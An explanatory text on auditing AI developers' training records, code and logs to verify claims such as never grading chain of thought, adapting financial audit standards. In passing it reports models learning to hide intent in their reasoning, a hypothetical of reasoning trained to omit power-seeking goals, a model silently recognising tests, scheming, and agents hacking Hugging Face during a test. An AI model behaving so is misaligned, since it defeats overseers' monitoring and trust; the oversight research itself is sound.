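# Auditing training records, code and logs to check frontier developers' claims about training

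## Claims about training and why testing the model does not settle them

An audit of training records examines the data lists, settings, code and logs that an AI company produces while training a model, to check what the company says about that training. Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their statements about how they trained a model, called training claims here, appear in system cards (the technical reports that accompany a model's release), risk reports and legal disclosures. Evaluators, the outside people or organisations that assess a developer's models or practices, usually get access to a model after training has ended, when they can question the model but can't observe its training.

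The gap matters a good deal for models that reason in writing. Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action, and developers can run monitors over it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes these monitors as automated systems that read the reasoning and flag suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. They are useful only while the text reflects what the model is about to do. OpenAI reported in 2025 that this property is fragile, because models under strong direct supervision of the chain of thought can learn to hide their intent and go on misbehaving. A reader therefore has to know whether anything in training rewarded or punished the reasoning to know how far to trust it.

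### The stages of training and the records they leave

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training run is one execution of code that changes those weights, and a finished model is the product of many runs.

Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers and filters an enormous body of text, then has the model predict each successive token (a word or piece of a word), adjusting the weights to make the correct token more probable. Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it collects public web pages with a crawler that follows site operators' instructions and stays out of password-protected pages. A well-run project keeps its filtering code, counts of what the filters removed, and a data manifest, which lists the sources and files in the corpus with their versions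 and sizes. Each run has a run configuration, the file of settings that determines its data, its code version and everything else it does. Code commits, the dated entries in a version-control system, show who changed the training code and when. During the run, software writes an experiment log of metrics, errors, restarts and manual interventions, and periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. The run also leaves traces outside the research team, in the cluster's job records and compute bills.

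The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses written by people or by other models. The datasets are far smaller than the pretraining corpus, and their origin matters more. The AI safety group Redwood Research reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, its outside assessment of an OpenAI post, that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of earlier ones. A later model could therefore inherit habits of reasoning from an earlier one, and checking a claim about its training may require records from the earlier model's training. The useful records for this stage are the dataset versions, notes on who or what wrote each response, and the instructions to paid workers.

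In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The developer builds environments, which are settings where the model acts and receives a score. A typical environment might contain a piece of software with a bug and a hidden set of tests. An episode (also called a "rollout" or "trajectory") is one attempt at one task, with its transcript and reward. A grader scores the episode, which determines the reward. The grader may be a short program that runs the hidden tests, or another language model that reads the transcript. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded attempts more likely.

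One of the most disputed claims about training is that no grader took the chain of thought into account. If *x* is the task, *c* the chain of thought, *y* the answer or action, and *R*(*x*, *c*, *y*) the reward, the claim means that *R*(*x*, *c*, *y*) = *R*(*x*, *c′*, *y*) for any two chains of thought *c* and *c′*, so changing only the reasoning never changes the reward. The claim concerns only what went into the reward. Training still alters the reasoning, because a high reward makes the whole attempt more likely, including its reasoning.

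Reinforcement learning leaves the richest records: environment code, graders and their prompts, configurations that show which environments a run used, stored episodes with their rewards, and successive checkpoints. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a proposal from an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds to this list how the developer responded to warning signs. For example, a team might notice odd behaviour, go back to an earlier checkpoint, fix a grader or add a dataset, and continue the run. The log may show the restart, but the reason for it is more likely to be in internal messages, tickets and meeting notes.

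### Four kinds of training claim

Some claims are about something the developer did. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that it uses advanced filtering to reduce personal information in its training data. Evidence for such a claim is fairly easy to find, since a filter has code, a date and a count of removed documents. But the claim is weak, because removing a single address would be enough to "reduce" personal information.

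Developers also claim not to have done certain things. On 5 December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its Claude Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. Such a claim covers every run and every environment, so one exception makes it false. Redwood notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both later found that they had accidentally exposed chains of thought to grading while training some of their models.

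A third group of claims gives quantities, such as the number of tokens, the share of episodes, or the growth in compute from one model to the next. These claims are often hard to check because the denominator is unclear. OpenAI said that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but Redwood could not tell from the post how much of the reinforcement learning that percentage referred to. Developers may also give quantities in bands too wide to check a more precise figure. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion text tokens, the highest of three bands, which would include a corpus of either 11 trillion or 100 trillion.

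Finally, a developer may claim that it followed a process, for example that an engineer reviewed every run before launch. Anthropic's statement in the Opus 5 card that it conducts "due diligence" on its training data is a loose claim of this kind. Testing the model gives especially weak evidence about process claims, because a reviewer can approve a faulty run and a run that nobody reviewed can still turn out fine.

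### What queries to the finished model leave open

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave an early statement of the problem. Black-box access lets an evaluator write inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the internal activations and the ability to train the model further. The paper introduced the phrase "outside-the-box access" for information about how a system was developed, such as source code, documentation, training data and internal test results. It matched evaluation techniques to forms of access and placed the evaluation of data and methodology under outside-the-box access alone. An evaluator with a complete copy of the weights could still be unable to do either, because the weights result from training but contain no record of it.

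Casper and colleagues were mainly looking for flaws in models, and they valued training information because it helps evaluators design tests, find clues and trace problems to their source. Their point about queries also applies to training claims. Queries can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can guarantee anything about a black-box system. Occasionally a query does refute a training claim. If a model recites at length a document that the developer says it excluded, the claim is doubtful, though a copy may have slipped in from elsewhere. If the model fails to recite the document, that is very weak evidence that the document was excluded.

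In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Even if Google was right, its argument applies only to performance, not to claims about how a model was trained, such as what a grader read eight months ago.

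A test is more informative when its result would be more likely to differ if the claim were false. The odds that a claim is true after a result *E* are the prior odds multiplied by P(*E* | claim true) / P(*E* | claim false). Suppose a reader starts with odds of 9 to 1 that no grader read the model's chain of thought during training. The model then passes a test that 99% of models trained without such a grader would pass, as would 90% of models trained with one. The ratio is 1.1, so the odds rise to 9.9 to 1 and the reader's confidence rises from 90% to just under 91%.

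Redwood worked through a real case of this. OpenAI had disclosed its accidental grading and argued that the damage was probably slight, on two grounds. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards the graders gave, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. The score comes from OpenAI's work on measuring monitorability, for which OpenAI built a suite of 13 evaluations across 24 environments. Redwood then described a harmful history that fits both observations. In 0.1% of the affected episodes the model's reasoning mentions power-seeking goals, and the grader marks down those episodes and no others. Over the run the model learns to leave such goals out of its reasoning. Nothing else about the reasoning changes, so the score stays where it was. With the grader scoring 1.5% of episodes, the pressure falls on 15 episodes in a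 million. (Redwood's text puts the product ten times higher, apparently by a slip.)

Redwood thought this unlikely. It tentatively put the chance that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying matter at roughly 3%, and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure had caused. The tests ruled out a large, crude effect but not a small, selective one. Stored episodes could reduce the remaining uncertainty by showing whether such mentions occurred and what reward they received. Knowing the total amount of reinforcement learning could also help, but OpenAI withheld it as commercially sensitive. OpenAI did rerun training for a sister model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but an evaluator with only query access cannot repeat that.

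Tests provide even weaker evidence when a model can recognise them. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported in April 2026 on results from Anthropic's interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. The tools indicated that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test but did not say so in its written reasoning. An evaluator reading only the transcripts would have missed all of these cases. The figure does not measure how often suspicion changed the model's behaviour, but it means that evaluators cannot simply assume the model behaves the same way outside tests.

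Apollo Research raises a related concern about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A tendency to scheme might be detectable at a checkpoint midway through training but not at the final one, so tests of the final checkpoint would miss it. Apollo argues that scheming is likely easier to detect during training, though it says it is very uncertain about this. It also plans to carry out assessments during training itself, which gives it a stake in the answer.

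Testing is still necessary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because queries yield concrete evidence about the specific system under review. It adds that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", but the 29% figure casts doubt on that guarantee. The first point is stronger, because records can describe a model other than the one being sold, and an evaluator who reads only documents could not detect the mismatch.

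### What has changed since 2024

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, AI audits had no widely adopted norms, and the publicly known outside audits of proprietary models relied on queries and limited documentation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and publicly accessible products. What evaluators ask for has changed more. Brundage and colleagues, who include Casper, define an audit as including verification of developers' own claims, and they want access to training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff.

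They also grade assurance, meaning how confident a review entitles its readers to be, on four levels. Level 1 is the peak of current practice. At level 4, an evaluator could rule out materially significant deception by the developer, but they consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Some practice has moved in the same direction. OpenAI describes one exercise in which outside assessors reviewed the methods and evidence behind its claims rather than running their own evaluations, because few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure the experiments needed.

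### The questions a review has to answer

Before opening any record, an evaluator has to check whether the claim is precise enough to test. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April and amended it three days later to clarify that red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to defeat a safeguard, had covered one key component of its training monitoring system and not the full system. A reviewer checking the original wording could have confirmed that red-teaming took place without noticing that it covered only one component.

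The claim "We do not train against the chain of thought" is even more ambiguous. Apollo describes a developer that notices alarming reasoning, fine-tunes on nicer-looking reasoning, and repeats this until the effect is hard to distinguish from direct training against the chain of thought. This could happen without any grader reading the chain of thought. A testable version of the claim would name the model and the runs that contributed to it, and state that no reward function or grader in those runs received chain-of-thought text as input. It would also need to address fine-tuning on selected reasoning separately.

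The evaluator must then work out which records are relevant to the claim. For the version just given, these are the run configurations, the grader code and the stored inputs to graders. The evaluator would check a claim about growth in compute against job records and bills, and a claim that engineers reviewed every run against dated approvals and the engineers' own accounts.

Those records most need to be complete when a developer claims that something did not happen. An auditor who finds no problem in a hundred configurations still has no evidence about a run that is missing from the list, and can't work out what share of the runs a sample covers without knowing how many there were.

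The records must also be authentic, meaning that the systems wrote them at the time and nobody has altered them since. How much this matters depends on how far the reader trusts the developer. Redwood judged OpenAI's post under three assumptions about what it left out. The post looked very reasonable if the missing information would favour OpenAI, and somewhat worse if the reader ignored assertions made without shared evidence. If OpenAI had selected its evidence to persuade, the post was "absolutely not convincing". An evaluator who works only from files that the developer chose and copied over has the same difficulty until some record outside the developer's control matches them.

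## How auditors gather evidence and which procedures fit a training run

In a financial audit, the company writes the accounts, keeps most of the records behind them and decides what to hand over, yet investors rely on the auditor's opinion. The auditing profession has written standards for gathering evidence under these conditions, and much of the method also applies to training records.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, and national regulators adopt it. The Irish edition is IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023). In the United States, auditors of public companies follow the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB's) *AS 1105*. Neither standard was written for claims about training. The closest fit is ISAE 3000, which covers assurance on subjects other than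 historical financial information and is published, for example, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). The IAASB is now revising ISA 500. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) includes a new definition of audit evidence to suit digital records, with comments due by 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027, so the existing version still applies.

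### Sufficiency, appropriateness and reliability

Auditors need evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. Under ISA 500, sufficiency is the quantity of evidence and appropriateness is its quality. Quality depends on relevance (how closely the evidence bears on the point being checked) and reliability (how far the auditor can trust it). An auditor needs more evidence when a misstatement is more likely, and less when the evidence is better. But under the PCAOB standard, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so if a database export is unreliable, examining more run configurations from it doesn't solve the problem.

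Both standards rank evidence by reliability, though ISA 500 notes important exceptions. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Internal evidence is more reliable when the company has effective controls over how its staff prepare and keep it. Auditors also trust evidence they obtain directly more than second-hand evidence, and originals more than copies. ISA 500 ranks documents above spoken accounts, so a record written during a meeting is better evidence than a later recollection. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who queries the developer's live experiment database has better evidence than one who receives a spreadsheet, and an engineer's message from the day a grader changed is better evidence than the engineer's memory of it eight months later.

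Auditors get more assurance from consistent evidence from different kinds of source than from the same items considered separately. If sources conflict, the auditor has to investigate further to resolve the conflict. A refusal can also be evidence, and ISA 500 gives the example of managers who refuse to provide a statement the auditor has requested. A developer's refusal to show an evaluator any grader inputs would be similar, although the developer might be protecting trade secrets.

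### The seven procedures

ISA 500 and AS 1105 describe the same seven procedures. Inspection means examining records or physical assets. Observation means watching people carry out a process. It gives evidence only about that moment, and people may behave differently when watched. An external confirmation is a written reply from a third party directly to the auditor. Recalculation means checking arithmetic. Reperformance means independently carrying out a procedure or control that the company's staff originally performed. Analytical procedures involve comparing figures with what the auditor expects from other data and following up the differences. Inquiry means asking knowledgeable people for information.

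| Procedure | Example in a financial audit | Counterpart for a training run | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Reading a signed contract | Reading a run configuration, grader code or a stored episode | What a particular run used or did not use |
| Observation | Watching staff count stock | Watching an engineer launch a run and seeing whether the launch checks operate | That staff followed a process on that occasion |
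| External confirmation | A customer's written reply about a debt | A cloud provider's written reply about the chip-hours it supplied | How much compute the developer used |
| Recalculation | Adding up a ledger | Working out again what share of episodes a grader scored | Quantities and percentages |
| Reperformance | Repeating a reconciliation of two accounts | Running a grader again on stored episodes, or a data filter on the same files | What a grader or filter does |
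| Analytical procedures | Comparing sales with goods shipped | Comparing a run's compute bill with the training steps in its log | Whether totals are plausible, and whether a record may be missing |
| Inquiry | Asking a manager about an unusual payment | Asking an engineer why a run went back to an earlier checkpoint | Reasons for decisions, with other evidence to back them |

Reperformance can extend to the training itself, if an evaluator has the checkpoints and compute to repeat a segment of a run.

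Under the PCAOB standard, inquiry of company personnel is never enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. ISA 500 adds that inquiry may reveal a misstatement but ordinarily can't show that there isn't one. This asymmetry is even stronger for training claims. An engineer's statement that a grader read the chain of thought is important evidence, but five engineers who say that no grader did may all be honestly mistaken. Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered their accidental exposures after the fact, and staff interviewed before the discovery would presumably have denied any problem. Auditors may also ask managers to confirm their answers in a written representation, which supports the other procedures but does not replace them.

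Timing limits what an evaluator can inspect. ISA 500 notes that some electronic information becomes irretrievable after a time, so an auditor may have to examine it before then or ask the company to keep it. Stored episodes take up a lot of space, which gives a developer an ordinary reason to delete them. An evaluator who arrives after release may find that the developer has kept the configurations but not the episodes.

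### Testing a control and testing the items

A control is a step a company takes to prevent errors or to catch and correct them. For example, a business might require a second signature on every large payment. The auditor can test this control by checking whether the second signatory really reviews payments. The auditor can also test the payments themselves by checking that each went to a real supplier for goods that arrived. Under the standards, this second approach is a substantive procedure.

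Suppose a developer's software removes the chain of thought from each episode before the episode reaches a grader. In a control test, the evaluator checks whether the software works and whether anyone can bypass it. In a substantive test, the evaluator reads the text that graders received and looks for any remaining reasoning. The substantive test gives more direct evidence about the episodes the evaluator reads. The control test can support a conclusion about episodes that nobody read, but only if they passed through the software, and those from an emergency run launched from an engineer's own script may not have done so.

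Before testing a control, the auditor identifies what would show that it operated and what would count as a deviation. CAQ (2019), guidance from the Center for Audit Quality, a US body for the auditing profession, warns that a sign-off on a review is by itself little or no evidence that the review was effective. Auditors look instead at what the reviewer did and investigated, and how the reviewer reached a conclusion. A developer's claim that an engineer reviewed every run before launch therefore needs more support than recorded approvals. Useful evidence would include comments on the configuration, questions about a new grader, and a few launches that the reviewer stopped.

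Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner seeking the higher of its two levels of assurance must test controls if other procedures can't provide enough evidence. An evaluator seeking that level would therefore have to test controls if the developer had deleted the episodes from its training run.

### From record to event, and from event to record

Auditors also have to choose where a test starts. An auditor who suspects that a company has recorded debts it doesn't owe can start from the recorded debts and look for the purchases behind them. That test can't find debts the company left out of its records. To find those, ISA 500 suggests looking at later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements, and delivery records that match no invoice. The first test checks for existence (did this happen?) and the second for completeness (is anything missing?).

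For a training run, an evaluator can take an entry from the developer's list of runs and find the corresponding cluster job, log and checkpoint. This shows that the run took place as recorded. To search for a run missing from the list, the evaluator starts from a trace that runs leave, such as a cluster job or a stored checkpoint, and looks for the matching entry. The starting point has to be independent of the list. If the developer produced the file of cluster jobs by looking up the runs on its list, every job will match an entry and the test will not reveal a missing run.

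Checking a claim that something happened mainly requires the first kind of test. If a developer says it filtered its pretraining data, the evaluator can start with the record of the filter and check that it ran. Checking a claim that something never happened depends much more on the second kind, because the claim covers every run. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors who use company-produced information must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. A developer's list of runs is company-produced information, and most of the evaluator's later work depends on it.

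### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 provides for two levels of assurance, which differ in the risk that the practitioner (the person doing the review) reaches an inappropriate conclusion about materially misstated information. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. The standard gives no percentage for either level, but limited assurance must still raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

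The difference is easy to miss in a published report. At the higher level of assurance, an evaluator might write, "In our opinion, no grader in the listed runs received chain-of-thought text." At the lower level, the evaluator would write, "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that a grader in the listed runs received chain-of-thought text." An evaluator who had examined very little could truthfully write the second sentence, so readers need to know what work the evaluator did.

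Reasonable and limited assurance also require different work. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner assesses the risks of misstatement, evaluates the design of the relevant controls, and uses more than inquiry to confirm that the company has put them in place. For limited assurance, the practitioner need only consider how the company prepared the information and concentrate on areas where errors are likely. But a practitioner who finds signs of a material misstatement must investigate further, even for limited assurance.

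Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner may accept an assurance engagement only if there are suitable criteria for judging the claim and the practitioner expects the necessary evidence to be available. If the company restricts the work so much that the practitioner will be unable to reach a conclusion, the practitioner must decline to treat it as an assurance engagement unless the law requires otherwise. If a developer lets an evaluator see only the configurations it selects, the evaluator could still publish an account of them but could hardly offer assurance about every run.

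### Working through one claim

To check the claim that "the reward never depended on the chain of thought", the evaluator and developer first need to agree on criteria. Read strictly, the claim means that changing only the reasoning never changes the reward. A narrower version is that no grader received chain-of-thought text. A small penalty for long reasoning would violate the strict version but could satisfy the narrower one, because the reward would depend on the reasoning's length without any grader needing to read the text. The criteria should also settle whether a summary of the reasoning counts as chain-of-thought text.

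The evaluator can then ask engineers how an episode travels from the model to the graders and where the software removes the reasoning. Their answers help show where failures are most likely, such as in a new grader, an environment bought from a contractor, or a run restarted in a hurry. The evaluator also needs a list of runs and needs to check it against the cluster's job records to see whether any are missing.

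The evaluator next checks the control by reading the version of the removal code that each run used and looking for any setting that switches it off. To reperform the control, the evaluator can put an unusual phrase into the reasoning of a test episode, pass the episode through a copy of the system, and see whether the phrase reaches a grader. If it doesn't, the test shows that the control works on that path, but not that every historical episode followed the same path.

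If the developer kept the graders' inputs, software can search all of them for text from the matching chains of thought. The PCAOB standard mentions examining a whole population as an option when auditors can automate the procedure effectively, which is easier with training records than with paper invoices. The search would miss reasoning that another model had summarised before grading, so the evaluator would also need to read some inputs.

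The evaluator can also rerun a grader on stored episodes with the reasoning replaced and the answer unchanged. A language-model grader may give different scores to identical inputs, so the evaluator has to score each version many times and compare the averages. This test is still weaker than reading the grader's inputs, because a grader that received the reasoning but reacted only to rare statements in it would give nearly every episode the same score whether or not the reasoning was replaced.

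An analytical procedure offers a separate, rough check. Suppose a run has one million episodes, each grader call should contain 2,000 tokens, and the average chain of thought is 10,000 tokens long. The grader should have processed 2 billion input tokens. If it also received every chain of thought, the total would be 12 billion, which anyone comparing the figures would notice. If it received the chain of thought in only 1.5% of episodes, the total would be 2.15 billion, and ordinary variation in answer length could hide that 7.5% increase.

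If all of this evidence agrees, the evaluator has good grounds for a positive opinion about the runs on the tested list. That opinion wouldn't automatically cover an earlier model whose outputs the developer used for fine-tuning. If even one grader input contains reasoning, the evaluator has to decide how much the exception matters.

### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts whose totals must balance, so removing one side of an entry leaves an imbalance that others can find. Training records have no such check, and an engineer can delete a run from the experiment tracker without making any totals disagree. Comparing job records with compute bills is a partial substitute, but it works best for large runs. A short fine-tuning run on selected reasoning might use too little compute to stand out in a monthly bill,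 even though it could matter a great deal to a claim about the chain of thought. Brundage and colleagues say that accounting for compute effectively is technically challenging, and that less intensive audits will probably have to take claims about compute usage on trust.

Auditors of a training run also have few outsiders who can confirm the developer's claims. A financial auditor can write to banks, customers and suppliers. For training, the main outside sources are cloud companies, which know how much computing they supplied, and chip suppliers, which know what they sold. Neither would ordinarily know what a grader read, and a developer that runs its own data centre may have no cloud company to ask. Even a genuine outside record is weaker evidence if the auditor gets it from the developer. When a company gives its auditor electronic information from an outside source, PCAOB rules now require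 the auditor to understand where it came from and to test either whether the company modified it or the controls over it. According to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), this applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An evaluator who receives a cloud bill as a file from the developer likewise has reason to ask the cloud company directly, because the developer could have modified the file.

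Financial statements follow an accounting framework that fixes what a company must report and how. System cards have no equivalent, and Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that are detailed enough to use. An evaluator can work around this by agreeing on criteria for each claim and publishing them with the result. But results from different developers will then be hard to compare, and a developer may press for criteria it already knows it meets.

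Materiality is even harder to judge. An error is material, roughly, if it is large or serious enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the information. Financial auditors can often start with a sum of money, but Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on how large a change in an AI system should be before an auditor has to look again. A percentage of episodes would be a poor threshold for the chain-of-thought claim. In Redwood's hypothetical case, a grader penalized only 15 episodes in a million but taught the model to hide its power-seeking goals. A larger exposure in which the reasoning had no effect on scores might do less harm. The evaluator would have to consider how much reasoning was exposed, what it contained and how the grader responded to it.

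### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues have tried to adapt these ideas to AI companies. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checks of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. They compare system cards to financial statements, which the company prepares and somebody else verifies. Some of them work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in the market they propose.

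Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to the whole review, but each implies a different amount of evidence about training:

| Level | Typical length | Evidence about training | What the review could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The developer's attestations about its training processes | Undisclosed runs, differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
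| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, compute allocation records, parts of the training data, staff interviews | Undisclosed runs, problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs and compute accounts with cryptographic proof of origin, all training data, authority to examine anything | Collusion between several parties, compromised monitoring or hardware |
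| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in the cryptography |

In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if there was investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were very uncertain about both dates.

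AAL-1 adds very little for a training claim, because the evaluator accepts the developer's attestation about training, which is much the same as the claim itself. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level. They acknowledge that some standards in other fields wouldn't recognise such work as an audit, but argue that it still provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. That argument is fair for capability tests, which the evaluator can run directly, but much less persuasive for what happened during training.

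Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with reasonable assurance, but an evaluator at this level assumes that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Under ISAE 3000, misstatements include omissions and can be intentional. An undisclosed run is one of the main ways a claim about every run could be false, and the table lists it among the things AAL-2 can miss. They partly answer this objection by pointing to financial auditing's weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and conclude that auditors must either say which kinds of deception they exclude or obtain unusually deep access. This works less well for accidental omissions, since a run that staff forgot to list could also go unnoticed. An evaluator checking a single claim could use the compute records available at AAL-2 to search for undisclosed runs more thoroughly than the level requires.

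A review of one model's training suits someone deciding whether to trust a monitor that reads that model's chain of thought, if the report names the model and the runs it covered. A favourable opinion on the company as a whole could conceal an exception in that model's training. Brundage and colleagues would probably object to checking a single claim in isolation. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about the part it examined but misleading about the company. For example, a developer could prove that it never graded one model's reasoning while it used a riskier model internally.

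## Listing every training run and sampling from the list

To check a claim about every training run, an evaluator needs a complete list of the runs before choosing any to examine. If a developer carried out 400 runs but lists only 380, no sample from the list, however large, can include the missing 20.

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) requires an auditor who takes a sample to gather evidence that the population is complete. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on sampling, auditors looking for omissions should select from a source that includes the omitted items.

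Records can be incomplete even when a developer cooperates. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. After their first visit they asked how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and after the second they reported gaps. OpenAI, which METR calls very forthcoming, then invited them back and gave them a more complete set. On that visit they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a group project, was an agent's name. Even the final datasets left out a small fraction of the activity related to the attack.

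### Building the list

The evaluator starts with the run registry, the developer's own list of its training runs. Each entry should give the run's dates, code version, configuration, starting checkpoint and saved checkpoints. The list should include failed and abandoned runs. It also needs a cut-off date, because a developer may continue to train a model after releasing it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions and conditions on which their validity depends, so the findings should state the cut-off date.

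Next, the evaluator compares the registry with the records of the cluster's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. These records show when each job started, who launched it, how many chips it used and for how long. A program can try to match every job to a registry entry, so the evaluator doesn't need to sample at this stage. Many unmatched jobs will be evaluations, data processing or customer use, which the evaluator can check from the code they ran. A job that loaded a model and saved changed weights was a training run, even if it was labelled as something else.

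One run may involve several jobs. For example, engineers might train a model for 10,000 steps, notice a problem, return to the checkpoint at step 8,000, replace a grader and continue to step 15,000. The registry may show a single run, but the evaluator should record three segments: steps 0 to 8,000, the discarded steps from 8,000 to 10,000, and the steps from 8,000 to 15,000 with the new grader. The first and last segments shaped the final weights. An evaluator who reads only the latest configuration will miss a fault in the original grader.

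The evaluator can also compare the list with the developer's stored checkpoints. Each checkpoint should belong to a listed run, and any that doesn't needs an explanation. Developers delete many checkpoints to save space, so the evaluator should ask for the deletion records as well.

All of this covers only the clusters that the evaluator knows about. A research team might have rented chips from a second cloud provider, with its own scheduler and storage. The evaluator can look for other clusters in the company's payments to computing suppliers and its inventory of chips. Finance staff keep these records for their own purposes, so a cluster missing from the research team's registry is less likely to be missing from them too.

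### Tracing the released model back to its parents

The evaluator can also search for missing runs by working backwards from the released model. They start with a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, a short code that will almost certainly differ if any weight differs. They find the run that saved a checkpoint with the same hash, then the checkpoint that run started from, and continue back to pretraining, where the weights began as random numbers.

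When one run follows another, the checkpoint the first run saved should have the same hash as the checkpoint the second run loaded. If the hashes differ, something changed the weights in between. The change may be harmless, since engineers often convert a model to less precise numbers before serving it to customers. The evaluator can repeat the conversion and see whether the result matches. If nobody can explain the difference, a run may be missing from the list.

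A model's history is often more complicated than a single chain. Developers may start several branches from one checkpoint and keep only the best. They may merge models by averaging their weights, which gives the result two or more parents. In distillation, they train one model to imitate another's outputs without inheriting its weights. They also use earlier models to write training examples for later ones.

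The evaluator has to trace where both the training data and the weights came from, because a model can pick up habits of reasoning from an earlier model's outputs. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI staff would now find it very hard to identify some past influences on earlier models' reasoning. It is also concerned that flaws will be hard to fix in later models that learn substantially from flawed ones.

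Tracing all the training data to its sources could lead back through years of models, so the claim needs to specify where the trace stops. A developer might claim that no grader read the chain of thought in any run that produced the released weights, or in the training of any model whose written reasoning the developer used for fine-tuning. That claim would exclude an abandoned branch unless the developer reused its outputs, though a claim about everything the company had trained would still include it.

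### Accounting for the compute

Matching jobs to runs works only if the scheduler recorded the jobs. Compute accounting separately checks whether the known jobs account for the developer's chip use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a data-centre operator could use it to show that it has not carried out a large training run. The operator adds up the declared and verified uses of its chips and compares the total with what the chips could have done, to show that too little capacity was left for such a run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a version in which developers could verify their workloads without revealing private details, for example to prove that they had not trained a model using more than a given amount of computation.

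Consider a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 chips over 90 days, which has a capacity of 43.2 million chip-hours:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Listed training runs | 21.0 |
| Serving models to customers | 13.5 |
| Evaluations and other research | 4.2 |
| Idle time and repairs | 3.9 |
| Unexplained | 0.6 |
| **Total capacity** | **43.2** |

The unexplained part is only 1.4% of capacity, but it is enough to run 1,000 chips for 25 days. The evaluator should find out which machines and dates account for it, ask for their job records, and check whether the chips were idle. If some compute remains unexplained, the published report should give the amount and the size of the training run it could conceal.

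Small runs are much harder to find from compute totals. Fine-tuning a model on 64 chips for two days takes 3,072 chip-hours, or 0.007% of this cluster's capacity, which would be lost to rounding. A complete scheduler record would still show the run as a separate job. Job matching is therefore better for finding small runs, while compute totals can reveal a large run that the scheduler did not record.

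The units also matter because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and a declared operation count may leave out the repeats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* gives the example of a training run that an operator declares as 10²⁵ operations, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An evaluator who compared these figures would find unexplained compute equal to half the declared total. Using chip-hours for both figures avoids the problem. If only operation counts are available, the evaluator can look up the recomputation setting in the run configuration and rerun a short segment to measure its effect.

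### How many items to examine

A complete list may contain far more training runs than anyone can review. The evaluator can then take a sample and calculate how likely that sample is to reveal a flaw.

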